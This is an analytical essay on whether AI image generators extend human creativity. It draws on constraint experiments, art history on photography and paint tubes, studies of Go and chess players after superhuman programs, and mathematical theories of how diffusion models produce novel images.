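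Stokes describes three changes in Henri Matisse's work. By 1905 he had ruled out the continuous shapes and natural colours of his academic training and was painting in separate strokes of pure colour. In *La conversation* (1908–1912) he ruled out the broken strokes too and used flat, outlined shapes. Late in life, when illness left him bedridden and unable to paint at an easel, he cut shapes from coloured paper and told assistants where to paste them. Unlike the first two sets of constraints, the third was not his choice. Stokes allows that Matisse's work might have developed differently without it, though Matisse saw no break between his early pictures and the cut-outs.

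These histories are suggestive, but they are weak evidence that the constraints caused the good work. In hindsight, almost any change of style looks like ruling one thing out and putting another in its place. The histories also leave out artists who set themselves strict rules and produced nothing of interest.

### The rhyme experiments

Haught-Tromp tested the idea. In her first experiment, 64 students at Rider University wrote two-line rhymes for eight greeting-card messages, such as "Happy birthday" and "I am sorry". In one block they had to include a given noun, such as "frog", "vest" or "harp", and in the other they could write what they liked. Half the students did the constrained block first. Three student judges, who knew neither the hypothesis nor which rhymes had a required noun, rated each rhyme for creativity from 1 to 10.

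In the second experiment, 48 other students wrote down the first four concrete nouns that came to mind and then had to use them. Haught-Tromp excluded students who hadn't followed the instructions or had finished too little, which left 59 in the first experiment and 46 in the second.

| Average creativity rating | Given noun | Student's own noun |
|---|---|---|
| Rhymes with a required noun | 5.18 | 5.13 |
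| All free rhymes | 4.29 | 4.36 |
| Free rhymes written first | 3.83 | 4.14 |
| Free rhymes written after the constrained ones | 4.80 | 4.60 |

The requirement raised ratings by 0.89 points in the first experiment and 0.77 in the second. Both increases are a little under one standard deviation, which is large for a psychology experiment. Haught-Tromp measured the effect with partial eta squared, by which the requirement accounted for 53% and 46% of the variation left after setting aside the other effects in the analysis.

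A required noun such as "frog" might have impressed the judges simply because it is unusual in a birthday rhyme, regardless of how well the student wrote the rhyme. But the free rhymes, which had no required noun, scored higher when students had written the constrained rhymes first. General practice probably doesn't explain this, because in the first experiment the constrained rhymes scored about the same whether students wrote them first (5.23) or second (5.14).

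Haught-Tromp argues that people start with their strongest associations, which for a birthday are cake and candles. Having to mention a frog makes those associations hard to use unaltered, which pushes the writer past the clichés.

This result is a problem for the view that having more options leads to better work. The students who could write anything were already free to write about frogs. The requirement only reduced the range of rhymes students could write, yet they did better with it. Their difficulty was in choosing where to look among the possible rhymes, and a tool that adds more possibilities may not help with that.

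Writing greeting-card rhymes is very different from painting, and Haught-Tromp tested the carry-over only within the same task. *Constraints force people off the path of least resistance* (2026), an extract from David Epstein's book *Inside the Box*, describes a study with a similar result, in which toy designers were more creative when they had to use all of five randomly selected parts than when they could pick freely from a larger set.

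Other limits do harm. Haught-Tromp cites experiments by the psychologist Teresa Amabile and colleagues in which people were less creative when they were watched, expected to be judged or had agreed to a reward in advance. She also cites a study in which constraints on the task helped only motivated participants. Epstein accepts that too little time, money or autonomy is bad for people, according to The Spectator's *Stay within the lines to realise your full creative energy*.

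### Which limits does a generator remove?

A generator mostly removes limits that nobody chose, most clearly lack of training. But training also gives artists conventions to work against. According to Kaufman, Stokes thinks people need to master a field's standards before they can usefully change them. Someone who has never learned how painters usually handle shadow won't know which habits are worth ruling out, and she won't learn this from a generator that handles shadow for her.

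How much a lack of money limits an artist depends largely on the medium. In the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang points out that a film-maker's budget determines what is possible, whereas a writer can do much the same work with pencil and paper as with a word processor. Drawing is closer to writing, so a generator removes a bigger financial limit for someone who wants to show a burning city on film than for someone who wants to sketch her kitchen.

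Praising constraints can turn unpleasant when the constraint is a disability. Matisse made the cut-outs because he couldn't stand at an easel, but he also had assistants, fame and half a century of practice. His success is no reason to think that illness is generally good for painters, or to deny a tool to someone who can't hold a brush.

A painter who owns a generator can still impose constraints on herself, at least formally, such as using only three colours. Drawing by hand also becomes a constraint she can choose, because she now has another way to get the picture, just as black-and-white film became a choice after colour arrived. A generator can also supply constraints. Haught-Tromp mentions a training method called Creative Problem Solving, which uses arbitrary or randomly generated images to prompt original solutions. An artist could similarly make herself build a painting around the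 first image a generator produces, even if she dislikes it.

But chosen constraints are easy to drop. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because good intentions weren't enough. When Nick Cave formed the band Grinderman, he took away the instruments his musicians normally played, so they couldn't drift back to them halfway through a song. A generator does the opposite of Elster's devices by making the easy option quicker and less work. If the best ideas tend to come after the clichés have run out, an artist who can get a finished picture in seconds may stop too early. The rhyme experiments didn't test this, but they make it a reasonable worry.

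### Chiang's argument from choices

Chiang's main objection is that a person who writes a prompt makes few of the choices that go into the work. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, Chiang (2024) proposes that art "results from making a lot of choices". A writer makes roughly ten thousand choices in a ten-thousand-word story. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, and the program has to fill in the rest. It can average other writers' choices, which makes the result bland, or imitate one writer, which makes it derivative. Chiang thinks the same principle applies to pictures, though he admits that a painter's choices are harder to count.

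Several critics object to the definition. Tim Boucher, in *Yes, AI makes “Art”*, calls it vague. *AI can't make art, only you can* argues that what counts is the meaning a person gives the work through her choices, and that Chiang reaches the same conclusion near the end of his essay. Matteo Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, considers AI art real but not revolutionary.

Chiang offers his idea as a generalisation, so exceptions don't weaken it much, but counting choices gives odd results. Marcel Duchamp made very few choices about the form of *Fountain*, a urinal he bought, turned on its back and signed. An accountant makes thousands of choices in a year's books without producing art.

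His better point is that art requires choices "at every scale", and that the artistry lies in how the large and small ones fit together. A person who asks for a knight fighting a dragon has chosen the subject but not how the knight's weight falls on his back foot, which may be what makes the picture frightening.

Chiang also discusses a case that seems to count against him. The film director Bennett Miller made more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to get twenty for an exhibition at the Gagosian gallery, writing detailed prompts and having the program revise the results repeatedly. Chiang says that someone with such fine control over an image could deserve to be called an artist. He complains that companies have little reason to build for such people, because a product that takes months of work to use won't attract many customers. Miller said he couldn't get comparable results from later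 versions of DALL-E.

That forecast has proved only partly correct. The sketching and spot-editing controls in OpenAI's 2026 release give ordinary users some influence over small details. But the controls are also meant to save effort, the selling point Chiang distrusts.

### Is choosing a picture like making a mark?

Miller's numbers come to about 5,000 images for each exhibited work. How much choice this involved depends on how he selected the works, and information theory gives a rough way to compare the possible methods. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one image out of 5,000 in a single step gives about 12 bits. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so 12 bits is about as much information as two words of a prompt.

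Suppose instead that he saw the images four at a time, picked the best, and had the program revise it before showing him four more. Each round gives 2 bits, so 1,250 rounds give 2,500 bits, about as much as four or five hundred-word prompts. He sees the same number of images but steers the result about two hundred times as much. The number of bits doesn't measure whether his choices were good, but it shows why hours of revising differ from scrolling through a large batch, even when both end with a person picking a picture.

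Someone choosing from four generated images still has less control than a painter, who can put a mark anywhere. Inpainting narrows this gap by letting her select the knight's foot and regenerate it until the weight looks right. Combining pieces of several images narrows it further. But each piece comes with thousands of small decisions already made, which she can only accept or reject together.

Choosing may also be closer to invention than it sounds. In 1908, the mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested that the unconscious mind forms many combinations of ideas, and that a sense of beauty lets only a few of them reach awareness. The philosopher Paisley Livingston starts from this model in *Poincaré's Delicate Sieve* (2009) and rejects the view that artists deliberately select from options they already know. If Poincaré was right, a person sorting through generated pictures is consciously doing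 what inventors do without noticing. But Poincaré's combinations came from his own long work on the problem, whereas the generator's come from training on other people's pictures.

The web developer Heydon Pickering (2026) argues in *The AI Artist Paradox* that the user of an image generator is not an artist, whether or not the generator has agency. If it has none, she is a consumer of something its makers designed, and if it has some, it is the artist and she is only a commissioner or curator. The same reasoning would make a pianist a consumer, because someone else designed the piano, and a film director only a commissioner or curator, because she works through actors and camera operators who have agency. The user's control is a matter of degree, which Pickering's argument does not take into account.

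### Does following rules exclude creativity?

Another old objection is that computers only follow rules. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". The philosophers Dustin Stokes and Elliot Samuel Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, treat her remark as the classic statement of doubt that machines can be creative.

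Katherine Thomson-Jones's *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares generators with traditional art made by following rules. For Sol LeWitt's wall drawings, a familiar example, LeWitt wrote instructions that other people carried out. Thomson-Jones concludes that rules alone don't prevent creativity, so the simple form of the objection fails. But she holds that rule-bound work is creative only when an agent does it. A generator's rules model some functions of agency but, in her view, cannot produce agency itself.

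Whether she is right depends on what agency is. If agency consists in performing certain functions, a computer that models it well enough may have it, just as a calculator that models addition well enough is adding. But if agency requires having something at stake, modeling it may be more like modeling a storm, which doesn't make the computer wet.

The bounded-creativity argument requires only that people reach new works by using an image generator, whether or not the generator is itself creative. Similarly, an astronomer can find a new moon with a telescope that discovers nothing itself. But if Thomson-Jones is right, any creativity in a generated picture has to come from people, so how much they contribute matters more.

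### Ideas that form during the work

Joel Simon, an artist who has built AI art tools since 2018, thinks most current ones have the wrong design. In *Beyond Slop* he objects to tools that map an input to an output, because they are built on the assumption that the idea exists before the artist uses the tool. In his experience, an artist starts with a vague intuition and finds out what she is making by responding to the material. He cites a 1956 documentary in which Picasso, painting for the camera, turns a chicken into a vase and then into a face.

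Matisse's career fits this description. According to Stokes, Matisse wanted to condense sensation into a picture, but he could specify what that meant only by making one substitution after another as he painted. He could not have written a prompt in 1901 that described his later cut-outs.

Simon thinks that giving image generators more controls doesn't solve the problem. He compares them to a submarine's controls, which help the pilot get faster to a place that already exists. A synthesiser has just as many knobs, but the musician uses them to shape a sound while listening to it.

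Simon's criticism is stronger against the design of these tools than against how people use them. Hertzmann, for example, got the idea for his architecture series while making it. Simon anticipates this objection and argues that a person can revise a prompt a hundred times without getting anything novel, because she is still exploring a space that the model has fixed. Watching artists at work can't settle this claim, because it is about what models can produce.

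Simon's own first tool suggests that choosing among outputs can be exploratory. Artbreeder, which he launched in 2018 as GanBreeder, let people pick an image, generate "children" from it and cross it with others. Users found strange hybrids that, he says, nobody would have thought to prompt for. Artbreeder was based on Picbreeder, an earlier site for breeding pictures. Picbreeder's users apparently reached its most complex images because they weren't aiming for them. Simon reports that the site's makers later tried to reach those images directly and failed.

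Then portrait models arrived, Artbreeder became popular on TikTok in 2020, and many people began using it to recreate existing characters. Artbreeder still had its breeding controls, but the new users already knew what they wanted to make.

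## Did earlier technologies widen what people made?

Defenders of image generators often compare them with the camera, which also made pictures that had previously required a trained artist. Joshua Leigh, in *The algorithmic atelier*, describes a recurring pattern in which established artists condemn a labour-saving tool and later adopt it. Queen, for example, stated in its album notes until 1980 that it used no synthesisers. Iron Maiden made a similar statement in 1983 and began using guitar synthesisers three years later.

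These stories suggest that artists' first reactions poorly predict what they will eventually accept, but the stories are weaker evidence that new tools widen what artists make. Leigh chose tools that caught on, and a tool can catch on while making everyone's work sound or look more alike. It would be better to compare the work people made before and after a tool arrived, including the kinds of work that disappeared.

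### Photography and the portrait trade

Charles Baudelaire made the best-known attack on photography in his review of the Paris Salon of 1859. He complained that the public mistook exactness for art, and he called photography a refuge for painters too untalented or lazy to finish their training. He was happy for it to serve science and the arts by recording ruins, books and manuscripts, but he wanted it kept out of imaginative work. In private he was less strict. He sat for the photographer Nadar, and in 1865 he wrote to his mother asking for her photograph.

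Baudelaire also wrote that painters were increasingly painting what they saw instead of what they dreamed. If he was right, photography was narrowing painting by making accurate depiction the standard for every picture.

Photography most clearly hurt the painters of portrait miniatures, small likenesses often done in watercolour on ivory. Their trade collapsed within a generation. Some found work colouring photographs by hand, while rich sitters kept paying for portraits in oils. The critic Walter Benjamin wrote in 1931 that most miniaturists had become photographers by 1840, but that date is too early. Louis Daguerre's process became public only in August 1839, and sitters at first had to keep still for minutes.

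However, cheap card photographs in the 1850s and 1860s let a great many people who could never have paid a painter own a picture of their parents. Photography also nearly ended a craft whose effects it did not reproduce.

Benjamin later argued that people had wasted effort debating whether photography was an art, when they should have asked whether it had changed the nature of art. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* applies his point to image generators. People have traditionally expected an artist to envision, plan and execute a work, and photography upset that expectation long before generators took over the execution.

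### Did photography cause Impressionism?

In the popular account, photography freed painters from having to record reality. Salvado (2023), for example, wrote for the Australian science agency CSIRO that art moved on to "impressions" and abstraction once photographs could meet the demand for likenesses.

Salvado gives no evidence for this, and the dates fit badly. He says photography met the demand by the end of the nineteenth century, but Monet painted *Impression, Sunrise* in 1872. Salvado also describes the Impressionists as artists who "began painting what they saw", which is almost exactly what Baudelaire had complained about, so the same paintings can apparently be read as either moving away from photography or giving in to its influence.

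A more careful version is that painters moved towards what cameras couldn't do. Early photographs had no colour and blurred anything that moved, and the Impressionists specialised in colour and passing light. That is plausible, but painters were interested in these effects before photography. John Constable made studies of clouds in the 1820s, and J. M. W. Turner had been painting scenes with forms blurred by light for years when Daguerre announced his process. Parisian painters of the 1860s also had access to Japanese prints, new pigments and railways into the countryside.

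Photography reduced demand for painted portraits most, so if lost demand had driven painters away from realistic detail, one would expect portrait painters to have changed first. But much of the early Impressionists' most distinctive work was landscape, and academic painters such as Jean-Léon Gérôme went on selling minutely detailed pictures for decades. The case that photography led to abstraction is weaker still. Wassily Kandinsky and others turned to abstraction around 1910, some seventy years after the daguerreotype, and Kandinsky explained the move mostly in terms of music and spiritual life.

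Photography may well have been one cause among several. To show how much it mattered, historians would need to compare similar groups of painters with and without access to photographs, but photography spread too quickly for them to find such groups.

There is better evidence that cameras extended what painters could make in one specific way, by recording movement too fast for the eye to follow. In 1878 Eadweard Muybridge used a row of cameras to photograph a galloping horse. Painters had usually shown the gallop with the front legs stretched forward and the hind legs stretched back. The photographs showed that a galloping horse has all four feet off the ground when its legs are gathered beneath it. Edgar Degas later drew from Muybridge's photographs.

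### Paint in tubes

In 1841 the American portrait painter John Goffe Rand patented a collapsible metal tube for paint. Painters had usually carried oil paint in pigs' bladders, which they pierced with a tack and could not reseal properly. With tubes, a painter could take a dozen colours into a field and work there for hours.

Paint tubes made outdoor painting much easier, but other things had to change before painters exhibited the results as finished work. Constable and Camille Corot had already painted oil sketches outdoors in the 1820s, and three decades passed between Rand's patent on the paint tube and *Impression, Sunrise*. Jean Renoir recalled his father, the painter Auguste Renoir, saying that there would have been no Impressionism without paint in tubes, but that claim is probably too strong.

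Ready-made paint also had a drawback. Leigh notes that apprentices in the old workshops ground pigments in exchange for training. Commercial paint-makers had taken over much of this work before 1841, and tubes made it even easier for painters to know little about their materials and depend on the manufacturer's recipe. Some of Vincent van Gogh's reds have faded badly because their dyes were unstable.

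The paint tube fits the bounded-creativity argument well, since it loosened a practical limit and painters then made different pictures. But the tube supplied only paint and left every decision about the picture to the painter, whereas an image generator determines part of the picture itself.

### What Go players did after AlphaGo

Unlike painting, Go has records that let researchers measure change move by move. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol. Strong programs became publicly available the next year, and professionals began to study with them.

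Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They measured quality with KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The human's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 54% of the time and the human's 51%, the human scored 97.

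To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before in their records. The earlier that move came, the more novel the game. More than half of these moves came before move 10.

Quality had improved comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. The researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between players and between stages of the game, gives these averages in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before 2016:

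| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First unprecedented move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Moves that left the known path used to be about 0.6 points worse than other moves, but afterwards they were about 0.1 points worse. A likely reason is that players could check an unfamiliar idea with a program before risking it in a tournament.

Players might have improved only by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would be little help. They found it in moves that differed from KataGo's choice, in replies to opponents who had just played a move KataGo would not have chosen, and in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game is unprecedented. When they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier records, so that copied ideas would no longer count as new, the rise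 in novelty hardly changed. This is good evidence that players learned something they could apply themselves, but it is still a before-and-after comparison, and the researchers leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

### More novel and more alike

This kind of novelty can rise even if players don't become more different from one another. If everyone switched from an opening with 50,000 recorded games to one with 500, their games would sooner reach positions that aren't in the records, because there are fewer earlier games to match. Yet they would all be playing the same opening.

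Something like this seems to have happened in the corners of the board, where players begin with standard exchanges called joseki. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared the first eight alternating moves in a corner across nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. The four most popular patterns made up 8–13% of the total each year before 2017. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. The chance that two randomly chosen corners had the same pattern rose from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20.

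The pattern that became most popular had almost never appeared before the programs, and it soon accounted for 18.7% of the total, so players were converging on something new. The best players converged most. In 2021 the top ten patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the highest-ranked tenth of professionals, against 52.6% for the lowest-ranked tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that strong players are better able to understand moves that the programs don't explain. Players also spent less time on these opening patterns and more on later stages, where preparation is less useful.

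AI looks less important over a longer period. Bret Beheim's *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) covers 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and mostly compares their first two moves. These openings were least varied in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and their variety rose moderately when AI programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate soon returned to its earlier level, and no new families of openings appeared.

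The great expansion in Go openings came in the early twentieth century and culminated in the 1930s, when young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen tried radically unfamiliar openings without computers. Beheim found that variety after the Second World War was highest when players belonged to many small communities, and that it declined as those communities merged into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes that anyone who blames AI for convergence has to separate the effect of the programs from that of the networks through which players share ideas.

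These results are compatible because the first two moves and the corner patterns are choices at different scales. Broad openings had already become less varied before AI, but detailed corner play had not, and the sudden jump after 2017 is hard to explain without the programs. Similarly, painters could keep their old range of subjects while all starting to light them alike.

Later stages of the game changed differently. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another. They used KataGo to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and areas changed together. Professional games from 2016 onwards scored higher than earlier ones, which means players left more connected fights unresolved. But the rise began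 after 2008, when Go programs were still weaker than professionals, so superhuman AI cannot explain all of it.

Go players disagree about whether the game has gained from AI. One professional told Google DeepMind (2017) that AlphaGo's play "makes us feel more free". The forum user towforce (2026), in *Article*, quotes Lee Sedol's later comment to MIT Technology Review: "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans find modern openings repetitive, and that the top-ranked Shin Jin-seo matches AI's choices over 37% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show copying, because about 40% of the moves in the game records Shin and colleagues studied matched KataGo's choice, and most of those records predate the program.

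### Learning chess from AlphaZero

The strong version of the bounded-creativity argument requires that a machine find something people would not have found, and that people be able to use it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested both requirements in chess with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, without using human games.

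Researchers searched the numbers inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that accompanied particular plans. They kept the patterns that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples, then turned them into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting is, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to begin regrouping on the other side.

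After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters found its moves more often. Four grandmasters are too few to show how general the effect is, and the experiment measured success by agreement with AlphaZero. Still, it is some of the most direct evidence that a machine can encode usable ideas from outside human practice, and that experts can learn them from examples without a verbal explanation.

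Ordinary chess players seem to use computers less adventurously. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) grouped players on an online platform by how much AI feedback they had received. Groups with more feedback used a less diverse set of openings (a correlation of −0.59). Players who seek feedback may differ in other ways, so the feedback may not be the cause. In a survey of chess experts for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style, though this is their impression rather than a measurement of games.

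### Where the comparisons fail

A camera records light from the world, so Muybridge's photographs could correct a mistake that painters had repeated for centuries about how horses gallop. An image generator trained only on paintings from before 1878 would have learned that mistake. Today's generators would show the gallop correctly, but only because they also learn from photographs that people had already taken of horses.

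Photography also left painters work that a camera in 1870 could not do, such as showing colour, an angel or a battle that nobody had photographed. A generator can attempt all of these in most familiar styles, so an illustrator who loses one kind of work to it has no equally obvious alternative. Leigh, who generally stresses continuity with older tools, accepts that generators automate far more of the work.

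The Go studies are limited in a different way because they measure how people play without AI help. A professional studies with KataGo at home but must choose each move in a game unaided. The equivalent in art would be a painter who spends a year looking at generated pictures and then paints without them. The improvement in Go players' moves is weak evidence about artists who exhibit the generator's own output.

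Go also differs from art in that a game has a winner. A program can find out whether a strange move works by playing it millions of times against itself, and players can trust the result. This probably made it easier for professionals to try new moves, but it also gave them all a reason to adopt the same corner patterns. Art has no such test, and a painter may do well by avoiding what everyone else is doing. Artists may therefore get less useful novelty from generators than Go players got from programs, and feel less pressure to work alike.

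Like an image generator, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned from human work. It then improved by playing against itself, and its 37th move in the second game astonished the professionals watching. But AlphaGo could use wins and losses to distinguish good unconventional moves from blunders. An image generator learns from human pictures and human preferences, and neither can establish that an unexpected picture is better than familiar ones.

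## Can a generator go beyond its training images?

Many critics of image generators think that a program trained on human pictures can only blend those pictures. If they are right, premise 3 of the bounded-creativity argument is doubtful, because the people who made the originals could probably make the blends too.

Stable Diffusion is far too small to store compressed copies of more than a tiny fraction of its training images. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give its size as 890 million parameters and its training set as 160 million images. That is about five and a half parameters per image, while an uncompressed colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 numbers. This answers one version of the objection, made in a lawsuit that Abrahamsen and Yao (2023) quote in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, in which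 artists called the model "a 21st-century collage tool" that stores compressed copies of its training images and recombines them.

The objection is harder to answer if it does not rely on generators storing copies of their training images. Training pushes a network towards reproducing those images, so by that standard any other picture is an error, and the most obvious kind of error is a mixture of similar training images. Tom's Guide's *A new study just exposed AI 'creativity'* gives the popular version, that a generator is "remixing the pieces, not inventing new ones".

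### Interpolation and extrapolation

Critics who say that generators only blend their training images mean that generators only interpolate. Estimating the temperature at one o'clock from readings at noon and two is interpolation, because one o'clock lies between them. Estimating the temperature at midnight from the same readings is extrapolation, which is much riskier.

A picture takes many numbers to describe, so "between" needs a more general definition. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the convex hull, the same shape researchers use for the idea frontier. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the hull of the training data, meaning it is a weighted average of training points, and as extrapolation if it lies outside.

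When pictures have many dimensions, almost every new picture is an extrapolation. To lie inside the hull, a new picture must at least fall within the range of the earlier pictures on every feature, from overall brightness to the redness of one corner. Suppose there are 100 earlier pictures and 1,000 unrelated features. A new picture of the same kind has a 99 in 101 chance of falling within the range on any one feature, but only about a 1 in 500 million chance on all of them.

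Adding training images does little to make a new image likely to fall inside their convex hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the earlier ones only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and a number with more than 118,000 digits for the 786,432 dimensions of a 512-by-512 colour picture.

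Real photographs don't fill a ball evenly, so the researchers also tested a million of them from ImageNet, a standard collection. A trained network turned each photograph into 512 numbers. When the researchers kept only 10 of those numbers, 90% of new photographs fell inside the hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

By this definition, a new snapshot of a spaniel is extrapolation, even though it is an ordinary picture. The pixel-by-pixel average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph is interpolation, yet it looks like a double exposure and may resemble nothing in the collection. Whether a picture lies inside the hull is therefore a poor measure of its originality.

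The answer also depends on which numbers describe the picture. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, examined the last hidden layer of typical networks and found most new examples inside the hull. An example's closeness to the training examples also predicted a network's accuracy better than whether it was inside the hull. If "blending" means staying close to the training images in some sense that matters to viewers, we can't tell from geometry alone whether generators do it. Knowing how a generator gets from its training images to a new picture helps more.

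### Why a perfect model would only copy

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) worked out whether small image generators can go beyond their training images. They start from the premise that a perfectly trained diffusion model would produce nothing new.

Estimating the noise in a picture amounts to estimating the clean picture underneath. For a finite set of training images, there is an exact best estimate, and it is a weighted average of all of them:

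best estimate = w₁ · (image 1) + w₂ · (image 2) + …

Each weight is the probability that the noisy picture began as that training image. If x is the noisy picture, xᵢ a training image and a the noise setting from the training formula, then

wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − √a · xᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a))

so closer images count for more, and the preference sharpens as the noise clears. Suppose one image is closer than another by 1 unit of squared distance. When 1 − a is 0.5, its weight is 2.7 times as large. When 1 − a has fallen to 0.05, it is about 22,000 times as large.

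This creates a feedback loop. The picture moves a little towards the training image with the largest weight, which makes that image closer and its weight larger. By the end, one image has practically all the weight and the picture has become a copy of it. The starting noise determines which training image is copied.

Real diffusion models mostly produce pictures that are not in their training data, so they must be failing to learn the best estimate. Kamb and Ganguli set out to explain why they fail in a way that produces new pictures.

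### How two limits produce new pictures

The models they studied use convolutional networks, which have two built-in limits. One is locality, meaning the network estimates each pixel from only a window of pixels around it. The other is equivariance, meaning the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best estimate a network could make under each limit and worked out what it would produce.

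| Limits on the network | What it produces |
|---|---|
| None | Exact training images |
| Equivariance only | Training images shifted sideways, up or down |
| Locality only | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Locality and equivariance | Mosaics of training patches from any position |

Locality is the main reason a generator can go beyond its training images. The feedback loop runs separately in each window, so if two pixels are far enough apart that their windows don't overlap, one can move towards a patch of one training image while the other moves towards a patch of another. Neighbouring windows overlap, which makes neighbouring patches fit together.

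Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and windows of three by three pixels. A perfect model could produce only those two images. Under the local rule, a finished picture can be any arrangement of black and white in which each pixel matches the majority of its window. Vertical stripes satisfy this rule if every stripe is at least two pixels wide. On a 32-by-32 picture whose edges wrap around, there are almost 4.9 million arrangements of such stripes alone.

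To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks and compared the resulting pictures. They used four standard collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and celebrity faces. The median r², the share of the variation between pixels that the formula accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the collection. They had to measure the window size in the trained networks, where it shrank as the noise cleared, but everything else in the formula came from the training images. Predicting individual pictures this closely is strong evidence that they found the right mechanism for these models.

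The theory also reproduces the extra limbs that image generators are known for. In the later rounds, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of a picture can turn into a sleeve or a trouser leg regardless of how many the picture already has. Both the formula and the trained networks produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, often from the same starting noise.

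The generators that most artists use are much more complicated and usually include attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. This breaks the assumption of locality. For a small model with attention, the theory's median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the perfect copying model's 0.48. In many cases the network seemed to start from something like the predicted mosaic and turn it into a coherent object. Kamb and Ganguli don't yet have a theory of how it does this.

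Later work has extended and complicated the theory. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a similar patch-matching rule for models that corrupt pictures by swapping discrete values instead of adding continuous noise. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) explains why small windows work so well. The windows a model needs to remove noise from natural images are about as large as those it can learn to use without an impossibly large training set. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), locality can also come from the training data. Networks learn to use nearby pixels for varied photographs and more distant ones for aligned faces, and imperceptible edits to the training images can change which pixels they use.

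Kamb and Ganguli's minimal model needs no training, because a formula replaces the network, but the formula uses every training image at every step. Tom's Guide wrongly reported that the model had "no training data at all".

The theory partly supports the critics, since these models do assemble pictures from pieces of their training images. How much this restricts them depends on the size of the pieces. A five-pixel patch covers about a sixth of the width of a 32-pixel face and may hold a whole eye. In a picture a thousand pixels wide, it would hold only a bit of edge or texture, and a generator restricted to such patches would hardly be limited. For art, the important question is which large arrangements a generator can put together, and the theory leaves this mostly unanswered for models with attention.

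### What Google's mathematics proves

In July 2026 Google published another explanation, *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026). The art and design site Creative Bloq covered it under the headline *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?* (May, 2026). The theorems are in a technical paper, *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025), and are narrower than the headline suggests.

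In Chen's simplest case, the two training "images" are the numbers −1 and +1. A perfect model pulls every point below zero to −1 and every point above zero to +1, with a very sharp switch in the middle once little noise remains. Neural networks tend to learn smoother functions, particularly with weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights. The gentler slope makes points near the middle move more slowly, so they end up between −1 and +1.

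Suppose the gentle slope covers −0.5 to 0.5 when the smoothing starts. By Chen's formula, a point at 0.2 finishes at 0.4, which is in neither training example. A point at 0.6 lies outside the gentle slope and finishes at exactly 1, copying a training example.

Chen studies training points spaced evenly along a straight line and proves that when little noise remains, the smoothed function is close to the smoothest one possible for a given amount of error. Chen also proves that a model following this function will produce new points throughout the gaps between training points. In a space with more dimensions, the new points still end up on the line, because smoothing affects movement along the line but not movement towards it. If the line stands for the pictures that make sense, the model therefore produces new sensible pictures rather than blurs or noisy copies of old ones.

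The proof does not show that a trained network will learn this function. Chen's evidence for that comes from experiments on small networks, including some where the training points lie on curved surfaces in up to 20 dimensions. Chen describes the setup as "vastly simplified" compared with real generators.

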